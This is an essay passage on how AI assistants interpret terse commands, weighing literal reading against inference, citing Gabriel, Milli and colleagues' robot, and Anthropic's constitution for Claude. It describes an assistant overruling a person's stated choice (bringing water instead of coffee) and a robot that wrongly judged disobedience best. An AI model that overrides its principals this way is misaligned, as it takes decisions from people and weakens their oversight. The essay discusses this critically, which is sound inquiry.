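A short command often has no literal reading precise enough to make the assistant's behavior predictable. "Get me a coffee" doesn't specify a cup, and the words "tidy the folder" don't identify which files are junk. People also predict what listeners will do by expecting them to be sensible. Someone who asks for forks when there are three plates on the table would be much more surprised to get one fork than three.

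The other main argument is that the person has authority over their own coffee and evening, and is entitled to make a bad decision about both. An assistant that brings water has replaced their decision with its own, even if it is right about their sleep. This argument seems stronger to me because it doesn't depend on the assistant being wrong.

Respect for a person's authority is a reason to keep to their decision, which may differ from their wording. A shop owner who asks an agent to retry timed-out payments has decided to fix the checkout, but hasn't decided to charge customers twice. King Midas, in Gabriel's example, asks that everything he touches turn to gold and gets exactly that, but granting the wish as worded doesn't respect his authority.

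The same cases also support inference. Literal readings defeat the purpose of a command so often that researchers largely agree, as Gabriel reports, that they don't want assistants to be extremely literal. But an inference can defeat the purpose too, and with less warning. Some commands that look poorly worded are well worded and come from someone who knows more than the assistant. The robot that had no concept of a wet floor was as confident when it wrongly inferred a mistake as it would have been if the person had really made one.

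These arguments conflict less than they appear to, because an assistant can use an inference either to fill a gap or to overrule something the person said. Bringing three forks fills a gap without reducing the person's authority, while bringing water overrules them. An assistant should therefore infer freely when the words leave something open and a mistake would do little harm, and ask when a mistake would do serious harm. If it thinks the words are wrong, it should normally say so and let the person decide, which takes one question and respects both their purpose and their authority. It should follow an explicit limit, such as "don't touch the production database", literally, because people usually set limits where they don't want to rely on the assistant's judgement.

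When nobody is available to answer a question, following the instruction isn't always the safe choice. An agent that suspects a retry will charge customers twice does less harm by leaving the payment code alone until the owner returns.

### What Anthropic asks of Claude

AI companies have to turn such arguments into guidance for their models. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic published it in January 2026 and uses it in training. It says helpfulness should reflect care for people's "deep interests and intentions", and doesn't mean "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user".

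In Gabriel's terms, that phrase covers two different aims, which can conflict. Someone who asks for coffee intends to have coffee, though water would better serve their interests. The document tends to support giving them the coffee, since it also says Claude should treat people as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them".

In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic generally prefers judgement to fixed rules because whoever writes a rule can't foresee every situation, and a command taken literally has the same problem. But Anthropic also lists advantages of rules, including that they are predictable and don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them. It concludes that rules make most sense when mistakes are severe or when there is reason to doubt the model's judgement. A similar division would suit commands, with the assistant inferring what the person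 wants from ordinary requests and keeping closely to the words when an error could be disastrous.

Under the constitution, Claude should defer on one matter however confident it is. If people with the proper authority tell it to stop an action, it may disagree but shouldn't undermine them. Askell and Carlsmith explain that training is imperfect, so a model could have mistaken views or harmful values without anyone noticing. Milli and colleagues' robot was in a similar position when its model of the person was incomplete, because it wrongly calculated that disobeying was best.
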